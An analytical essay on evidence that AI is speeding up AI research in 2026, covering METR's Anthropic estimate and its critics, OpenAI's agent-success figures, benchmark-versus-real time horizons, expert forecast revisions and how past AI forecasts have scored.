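METR's pooled estimate of the AI-caused speedup, about 1.3x, implies only that researchers work two and a half to four times as fast. If the speedup is 2x and computing power matters more than labour, they would have to work 27 times as fast. That figure is large enough to cast doubt on at least one of the assumptions behind it.

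Cotra's calculation starts from the faster pace of progress, so it isn't evidence that the pace is faster. The only independent check Cotra offers is a set of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average in October was about 12x, which is close to 10x, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. If the staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 8x. Nobody knows whether people overestimate by the same factor when they think the speedup is this large.

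### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and showed that a 7x speedup of researchers would be enough to explain an AI-caused speedup of about 1.6x in overall progress. Within weeks, Tadepalli came to think that 7x was implausible and that METR had overestimated AI's contribution.

Part of the credit may belong to growth in computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. Tadepalli expects that it mattered about as much as AI's help. Anthropic could reply that it gave researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, so AI deserves some credit for the chips too. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because AI's help can grow as models improve, but a company can't keep raising the share of its chips it uses for experiments.

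Tadepalli also calculated that, with a 7x speedup, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up frontier AI. The 98% figure is consistent with research speed growing with the square root of the number of researchers, since keeping one researcher in 50 would then slow research by a factor of about seven. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

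OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that a researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. A full team is 1.67 times as large as one that has lost 40% of its members, and taking the square root of 1.67 gives an uplift of about 1.3x. The answer about computing power also gives roughly 1.3x on Tadepalli's assumptions. An uplift of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though Tadepalli thinks the true uplift was somewhat higher.

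The trade-off question has an advantage over the Slack polls because it makes people think about what they would lose. A researcher who remembers one report that took a day instead of a week may report a 5x uplift from AI in a poll, without considering how often that happens. Tadepalli, who had just had that experience with a review of METR's assessment, also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers. People who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

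But the 1.3x figure measures only the speedup that current models add over GPT-5.2, a capable model that OpenAI released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.3 times as fast, the total speedup from AI is about 1.7x. People may also be reluctant to say, even in a survey, that they would trade away most of their colleagues. And OpenAI's researchers may get less help from their models than Anthropic's do.

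If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model gives a 1.24x speedup. Another 1.1x from AI's help brings the total to nearly 1.4x. That matches METR's pooled estimate but is well below 1.9x, so Tadepalli's explanation works only if the lower estimate is right, AI helped more than the survey implies, or something else, such as hiring, also contributed.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models lagged well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026 but had largely caught up by November. If better internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. This counts against the idea that AI's help already determines which company leads, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of the whole field. All three companies could be speeding up together, and a company that is behind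 can learn from what the leaders have shown to be possible.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the first of two studies, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

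OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing its value as much.

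The second OpenAI study, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 18 November and looked more closely at whether the agents succeed. It covers how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on its own version of the ECI. Its most useful result for forecasting is that agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presented this as a sign that AI development could speed up.

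The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Monitoring training runs is useful, but automating it does little to speed up a project whose slowest step is writing difficult code.

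The study also helps to interpret September's announcement, because it shows that a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take two to four hours. OpenAI's intern claim therefore concerns how long a task its agents can complete, and a manager would also want to know how often they succeed.

The 46% figure also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, not just on the agents' ability. Researchers presumably keep some tasks that they expect an agent to fail, which would make agents look better than they are across all research. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI had already found in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks.

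Heavy spending is another sign that researchers value the agents. Udinmwen reported that some run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, or more than $5 million over a working year. But the researchers don't pay these bills themselves, so this is weaker evidence than METR's second trial, in which developers gave up pay to avoid working without AI.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam compared what agents do inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. OpenAI's figures came from the November study, and Google's came from the documents it published with its Gemini 4 models.

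Naam's extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. OpenAI found a horizon of about 12 minutes on its own work, and Google found about nine minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The gaps fall to 33-fold and 41-fold when each company's figure is compared with the extrapolated horizon of its own model. With the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, the gaps are 111-fold and 114-fold.

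Google's data matter because they come from a different company and lead to nearly the same answer. Tadepalli likewise found that Google's results on research automation were closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

Closing a 33-fold gap in time horizons would take about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. A forecast that used benchmark horizons to predict an Automated Coder (AC) in late 2027 would move to mid-2029 if its required horizon referred to real work. The delay would be shorter if the forecaster had already set a longer required horizon to allow for messier tasks.

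Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's results on longer tasks suggest faster growth. If the agents' success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, raising it from 23% to 46% at a fixed length takes nearly two doublings of the horizon. The agents made that gain in seven or eight months, which implies a doubling about every four months, close to METR's rate. Both results could be right if agents improved quickly on tasks of a few hours but still failed at some short ones for reasons unrelated to length.

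#### Objections to the comparison

Critics have raised several objections, and Naam responds to three of them. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the benchmark horizon. Naam obtained the 26.7-hour figure by converting ECI scores into time horizons, and METR's direct measurements suggest a lower one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. If its 80% horizon was shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, it was a little over two hours. Tenfold annual growth would have raised that to about eight hours by September. The gap with OpenAI's work would then be about 40-fold instead of 133-fold, though the jump with Mythos may justify a somewhat higher figure.

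Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead. Naam had almost no data from the company, and Epoch AI found that models with similar ECI scores can differ on real work when it tested them on its own tasks. But a 33-fold lead in time horizon would put Anthropic about 18 months ahead of OpenAI at the current rate of growth. That seems unlikely given how close their public models are, and a smaller lead could explain only part of the gap.

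The most damaging objection to Naam's choice of measure is that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or use a file it can't open, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible as stated, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, that would make the agent's 80% horizon look about 5.5 times shorter, but its 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent could reach 80% only by completing every possible task.

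OpenAI's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its agents succeed at nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, but their 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. The two lengths differ by a factor of more than ten, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5 in METR's tests. Success thus falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer, as one would expect if many failures have little to do with length. Naam's gap would therefore be smaller at 50% success, though probably still more than tenfold.

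The human times may not be comparable either. A researcher who knows a project can finish a task much faster than a capable engineer who is new to the project. The same task might count as 30 minutes in a company's records and several hours on a benchmark.

Allowing for all of this, the gap is probably real but much smaller than 133-fold. METR had already found that AI does worse on messy tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warned the day before Naam's essay appeared that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The gap also matters less for an AI company than for most employers. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if a researcher can run ten attempts at once and quickly tell which have failed. An AI company could therefore speed up its research considerably with agents that are too unreliable to work alone.

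### What more disclosure would settle

In early December 2026, outsiders could not choose between Cotra's account of Anthropic and Tadepalli's, largely because they lacked a few numbers that the company has. The most useful would be how much computing power it used for experiments in each quarter since early 2024. If that amount grew at its usual rate, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation would fail. If the growth rate doubled, METR's 80% would look too high. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which might have provided part of the answer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

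Anthropic could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question about how many colleagues or how much computing power they would give up to keep frontier AI. Comparing the answers would show whether Anthropic's staff really get far more help from AI than OpenAI's or whether emoji polls produce larger numbers. Ideally, both companies would ask about giving up all AI, so that the answers included help from older models.

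Naam's comparison lacks success rates on real tasks at Anthropic, sorted by how long the tasks would take people, and Naam has called for the company to publish them. Forecasters could work out how much of the gap comes from weak agents and how much from bad requests if all three companies also reported how many of their failures involved tasks that no one could have completed.

Publishing the AECI score of every model, including those Anthropic never released, would let others test the choices that moved METR's estimate between 1.1x and 2.9x. They would probably still not agree on a single number, because most of those choices fit the existing scores equally well. Scores from new models should help more. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice its old pace through the first half of 2027, a one-time jump will become a much less plausible explanation for the speedup.

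Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable for details of how it trains its models, but it applies less to these numbers. The company could publish an index of the computing power it uses for experiments, with the first quarter of 2024 set to 100, without revealing how many chips it has or what its researchers do with them.

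## What forecasters and experts say, and how they have changed their minds

Outsiders who can't check the companies' figures often rely on expert opinion. In early December 2026, forecasts in circulation of when AI will be able to do nearly all human work ranged from 2027 to the next century. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it exists because people answered different questions in different years.

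### Surveys, panels and platforms

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
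| AI forecasting experts | 2025 | Six years of AI progress packed into two | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 2025 | Six years of AI progress packed into two | 8% |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | 2025 | Share of the panel that will say in 2030 that progress was "rapid" | 23% |

The researchers' dates come from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people with papers at leading AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in a single year the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. In early 2026 the survey was still the latest large one of its kind, although it predates reasoning models and useful coding agents. Even at the time of the survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2027.

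The gap between tasks and occupations comes entirely from wording. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time, and a 69-year gap makes no sense as a view about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the fact that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But both groups had instructions to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. People who read the word "occupation" probably picture particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, and think of everything that could go wrong in automating them.

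Questions on forecasting platforms have wording problems too. One on the site Metaculus counts an AI as general only if, among other things, it could direct a robot to assemble a model car. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) running its laboratory well before that question resolved, so a forecast date in the 2030s on such a platform is consistent with a SAR in 2027.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the question closest to a sudden transition. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, three times the pace. AI forecasting experts put it at 20%, more than twice the estimate of superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long research projects.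 That is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started higher. So even when the superforecasters supposed that AI could do such research, they thought a threefold pace unlikely. They mainly doubted that automated research would speed up progress that much, and better coding agents alone would not remove that doubt.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Industry leaders expected much more from AI than the experts or the public did. The panel's 23% figure is a forecast of the share of the panel that would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030. The institute at first presented it as the probability of rapid progress, but after criticism from titotal and others, it restored the original question's wording in *Introducing LEAP*. An expert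 who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid, though only the second thinks clearly rapid progress might happen.

LEAP's respondents answered questions about timelines again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This was six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so the answers can't show how experts reacted to it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could favour this and still think a transition in 2027 is unlikely, because many people would want to slow down over a 10%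 chance of disaster.

### The AI Futures forecasts, one milestone at a time

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to track because it publishes dates for named milestones. But it has changed which milestone it emphasises, so differences between headlines about its forecasts can reflect a switch of milestone as well as a revised date. The table shows only the median date for the Automated Coder (AC).

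| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 at the latest | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Little change | Little change |
| November 2026 | 2027 at the latest | 2027 at the latest |

Some of these entries are inferences. Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 when the scenario came out, and automated coding should come before the explosion. Lifland's 2030 refers to the superhuman coder, which is somewhat harder to build than an AC, so his AC forecast probably slipped during 2025 by more than the two years shown. The November entries are inferred from the forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, because a SAR could almost certainly replace human programmers as well.

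Other forecasters also pushed their forecasts back in 2025. In August, Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that most ways for AI to fully automate AI research by then required a breakthrough that broke the time-horizon trend. But Greenblatt also saw a reasonable case for raising the odds of full automation by 2033, since the trend had held up. A single median date would not show that the same evidence can make 2027 less likely and the early 2030s more likely.

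The AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision moved its medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier. The Project made the revision mostly because time horizons had grown faster, but it also cited the commercial success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the group respects also kept predicting automated research even sooner than the group did. The group gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder (AC) by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt there would be one by then.

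In August the group changed its methods considerably but barely moved its dates. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60% because the model's estimate seemed overconfident.

The move in November was much bigger. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely in 2027. They calculated that AI's speedup of progress was already five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Yet when the group scored the scenario in July, it had found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 75% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). Both can be true, because AI's contribution to research might be ahead of schedule while benchmark scores and revenue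 lag behind. But that contribution should help raise scores and revenue, so such a large gap is odd, and it is some reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high.

### How the group arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date a SAR:

- **Research taste.** They took the recent pace of progress, held it constant and calculated when AI's taste would reach the level of a SAR. The answer was July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.
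- **Labour uplift.** Extending the speedup that researchers report for themselves gave mid-2028.
- **Levels of automation.** Anthropic had published a graph of how much of its research work AI does at each level of independence. Extending the graph gave late 2027.
- **Uplift per point of capability.** Extending the rise in how much each ECI point speeds up research gave July or December 2027.
- **Davidson's toy model.** This predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which would put a SAR some time in 2027.
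- **The filtered AI Futures Model.** Keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

The first and third methods are the most informative for a sceptic, because they don't assume that progress will accelerate further. By these calculations, Anthropic only has to continue at its current pace for another year. Davidson's model, however, assumes the feedback loop whose strength is disputed, so it can estimate when a SAR would arrive if there were an explosion, but it isn't evidence that there will be one.

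The dates span about 17 months, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the true uncertainty is wider. Nearly all the methods use METR's report or figures supplied by Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated its acceleration, several of the dates would all move later. The research-taste method also needs a threshold for a SAR, and nobody has seen a SAR. The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that they would change the main conclusion.

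The earliest of the six dates comes from the model that, even in its most aggressive version, had given the acceleration less than a 4% chance. The group's openness about that failure makes the forecasters more trustworthy but doesn't make the model more reliable.

### Other forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed people with very different views. He spoke to Christiano, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He then hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Nikola Jurkovic published another forecast on LessWrong, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026).

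| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR in 2027 | Likely |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% |
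| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% |

Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in a loop that produces, say, ten years of progress in six months. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly.

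They agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different, and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. The outcome will also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If no such AI exists by the start of 2029, that will favour Erdil's forecast over a 50% forecast by a factor of only 1.6, since Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance. If the AI does arrive by then, that will favour the 50% forecast by a factor of 2.5. Erdil's more specific predictions are easier to check. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

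Christiano's position is the more surprising, since he had long expected a later and more gradual transition. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view, including a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

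Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. That evidence is at least partly separate from METR's report, but generalizing from mathematics to other work raises the same doubts about tasks that are hard to check.

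Mowshowitz called it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he worried that some people now treated its arrival that year as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli is more skeptical and thinks TED-AI in 2027 is unlikely, because METR's report is about AI research and covers little other expert work.

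People can also give the same date for advanced AI and expect very different things to follow. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. Someone who answers two and someone who answers fifty both expect "AGI by 2028", but only the person who answers fifty expects anything like the world of AI 2027.

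### Are such large revisions reasonable?

A small change in probability can move a median forecast by years, which is part of the reason a forecaster who moves from 2028 to 2029 and back to 2027 can seem to be reacting to every piece of news. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance by the end of 2028 and adds five percentage points for each later year, so that the median is the end of 2030. If they raise the 2028 figure to 50%, the median moves two years earlier, though their probability has risen by only ten points.

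Tracking the probability of one fixed event is better. In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how to test whether such a probability moves too much. Let p be today's probability, written as a fraction, and q the probability after the next piece of evidence. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, and it falls from 0.25 at 50% to zero at 0% or 100%.

A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, because anyone who did should revise now. The average of the possible values of q must therefore equal p. It follows that:

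- The average squared movement, (q − p)², equals the average of q² minus p².
- The average fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), also equals the average of q² minus p².

So over many forecasts, a consistent forecaster's squared movements should add up to about as much as the fall in uncertainty. Larger movements suggest overreaction, and smaller ones suggest that the forecaster is too slow to change. Here is a made-up path with roughly the shape of the AI Futures forecasts, which moved later and then earlier:

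| Forecast | Squared movement | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 0.2500 |
| 20% | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| Total change | 0.1750 | −0.0100 |

A consistent forecaster can move 17.5 times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify, as the one in the table did, because the rule holds only on average and a single path can depart far from it by chance. For example, each new piece of evidence might work like a fair coin toss, moving the forecast from 50% to 80% or 20%, from 20% to 35% or 5%, and from 35% to 60% or 10%. Each forecast is the average of the two that could follow it, so this forecaster is perfectly consistent, yet follows the path in the table one time in eight.

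The ratio also shrinks once the answer is known, because uncertainty has then fallen by a total of 0.25. If the event happens, the last step from 60% to 100% brings the total movement to 0.335. If it doesn't, the total is 0.535. Even the larger figure is only about twice what the rule predicts, and one result of that size could easily be bad luck.

Running the test properly requires many resolved forecasts on unrelated questions. The AI Futures record has few of these, and most of its published figures are medians for events that haven't happened. Since August 2026, the forecasts have also explicitly excluded deliberate slowdowns, so a forecaster who had previously allowed for them would have to raise the odds of an early date without learning anything new about AI.

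#### How much one report should count

The size of the November revision depends mostly on how much a forecaster trusts METR's estimate. Suppose a forecaster started with a 10% chance that the world was "fast", where an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x by November had a 30% chance, and a 90% chance that it was "slow", where the same acceleration had a 1% chance. The overall chance of seeing it was then 3.9%, close to the figure the AI Futures Project reported. If the acceleration definitely happened, a consistent forecaster would have to raise the probability of the fast world from 10% to 77%.

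Nobody observed the acceleration directly, though. METR could have reported something like it even in the slow world, by mismeasuring progress or wrongly crediting it to AI. If the chance of that was 10%, the forecaster should raise the probability of the fast world from 10% to only 25%, which is a large increase but still leaves a transition unlikely. METR was uncertain about both the pace of progress and AI's share of it, so a false alarm in the slow world can't be very unlikely.

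Tadepalli argues that people have been revising their forecasts too fast and in a suspiciously one-sided way. Some posted online that METR's results had made them feel physically ill. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published evidence of a much smaller effect on its own researchers. Anyone who brought their dates forward after the first report should have moved them back at least slightly after the second, unless they had reason to think OpenAI's figures were irrelevant to Anthropic.

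Mowshowitz suggests instead that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. AI companies had been describing faster internal progress for months, so METR's findings should not have come as such a shock. Past errors fit this account. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found in an 18-month comparison that most groups had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Someone who has repeatedly had to revise their forecasts in the same direction may be right to make one large correction, but at the time it looks the same as an overreaction.

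### Shared evidence, social influence and money

Agreement among forecasters is persuasive only if they reached it independently, and in November 2026 they mostly hadn't. METR published its report on 5 November, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast on 10 November, and Jurkovic followed on 13 November, calling the report substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. Jurkovic also cited Greenblatt's calculation that the speedup METR reported does not appear in AI 2027 until around March 2027. That calculation starts from METR's figure for the speedup, so it adds no new evidence about how fast AI is improving. If the figure is wrong, all of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them will not correct the error.

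Forecasters also influence one another. The day after Christiano's interview appeared, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that it had contributed to the shortening of his own timelines, and cited Christiano's standing in the field. Learning from someone who knows more is sensible, and Kokotajlo also gives weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. But a reader who treats Christiano's and Häggström's views as independent counts part of the evidence twice. Someone who refuses to change their forecast because their friends are sceptical makes the same mistake in the other direction.

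Money and reputation could bias people on every side. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and benefits if investors believe its models are speeding up its research. It also risks tighter regulation if governments believe the same thing, so it is hard to guess which way it is biased. Erdil, the sceptic in Patel's debate, works for Google DeepMind and thinks it is too early to pause AI development, a view that suits an AI company. The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario set in 2027 and campaigns for a slowdown. An early date makes both the scenario and the campaign seem more important.

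Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. His call for a pause in algorithmic progress seems to go against the company's commercial interest, which makes it harder to dismiss as salesmanship. His one-in-three estimate could still be wrong, because sincere people can misjudge a technology nobody has built. The strongest new evidence would be independent of Anthropic's data, such as an assessment like METR's inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

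## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Scoring past forecasts against what happened is a way to judge forecasters without relying on their sincerity or reputation. Nobody has a scored record of forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability, because none has happened, but several groups have scored forecasts of the progress that would lead up to one.

### How forecasts are scored

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows one way to test this. For each of five kinds of task, the forecaster named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the forecasts are calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

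Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scorers average the result over many questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, the worst possible gets 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

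Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in several areas. OpenAI later raised its rating in three of those areas. The median forecasts come from Epoch AI.

| Risk area | Median forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |
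| Average | | 0.26 |

The median forecast did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, because one large miss outweighed two fairly good forecasts. But someone who was certain that nothing would change would have scored 1, so how good the median forecast looks depends on the baseline. Three questions are also far too few to judge any forecaster.

Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, since some questions are easier than others. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 on the ForecastBench benchmark and the general public scored about 0.121. A calibrated forecaster who was always 89% sure would expect to score about 0.098, and one who was always 86% sure would expect about 0.12.

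Many public records of AI forecasts don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't judge whether this 48% hit rate is impressive without knowing how likely each event seemed at the time. Most of the misses were about timing. In 2018 the report forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. That didn't happen within the year allowed, but chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. A sudden jump in AI capability forecast for 2027 could likewise come later than predicted.

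### A tournament and a survey

The best evidence from scored AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

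| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% each time would have scored much better than either group.

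The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of a break in trend, although simple rules like these can't predict one.

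AI Digest's survey covered a shorter period, and its respondents were much more optimistic about AI progress. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
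| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast most benchmark results well, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected. Part of that error came from the survey's out-of-date figure for OpenAI's revenue. The three companies' true starting revenue was probably about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to about $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold.

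People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose dates to trust. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree largely about how close such machines are once benchmark scores are high.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

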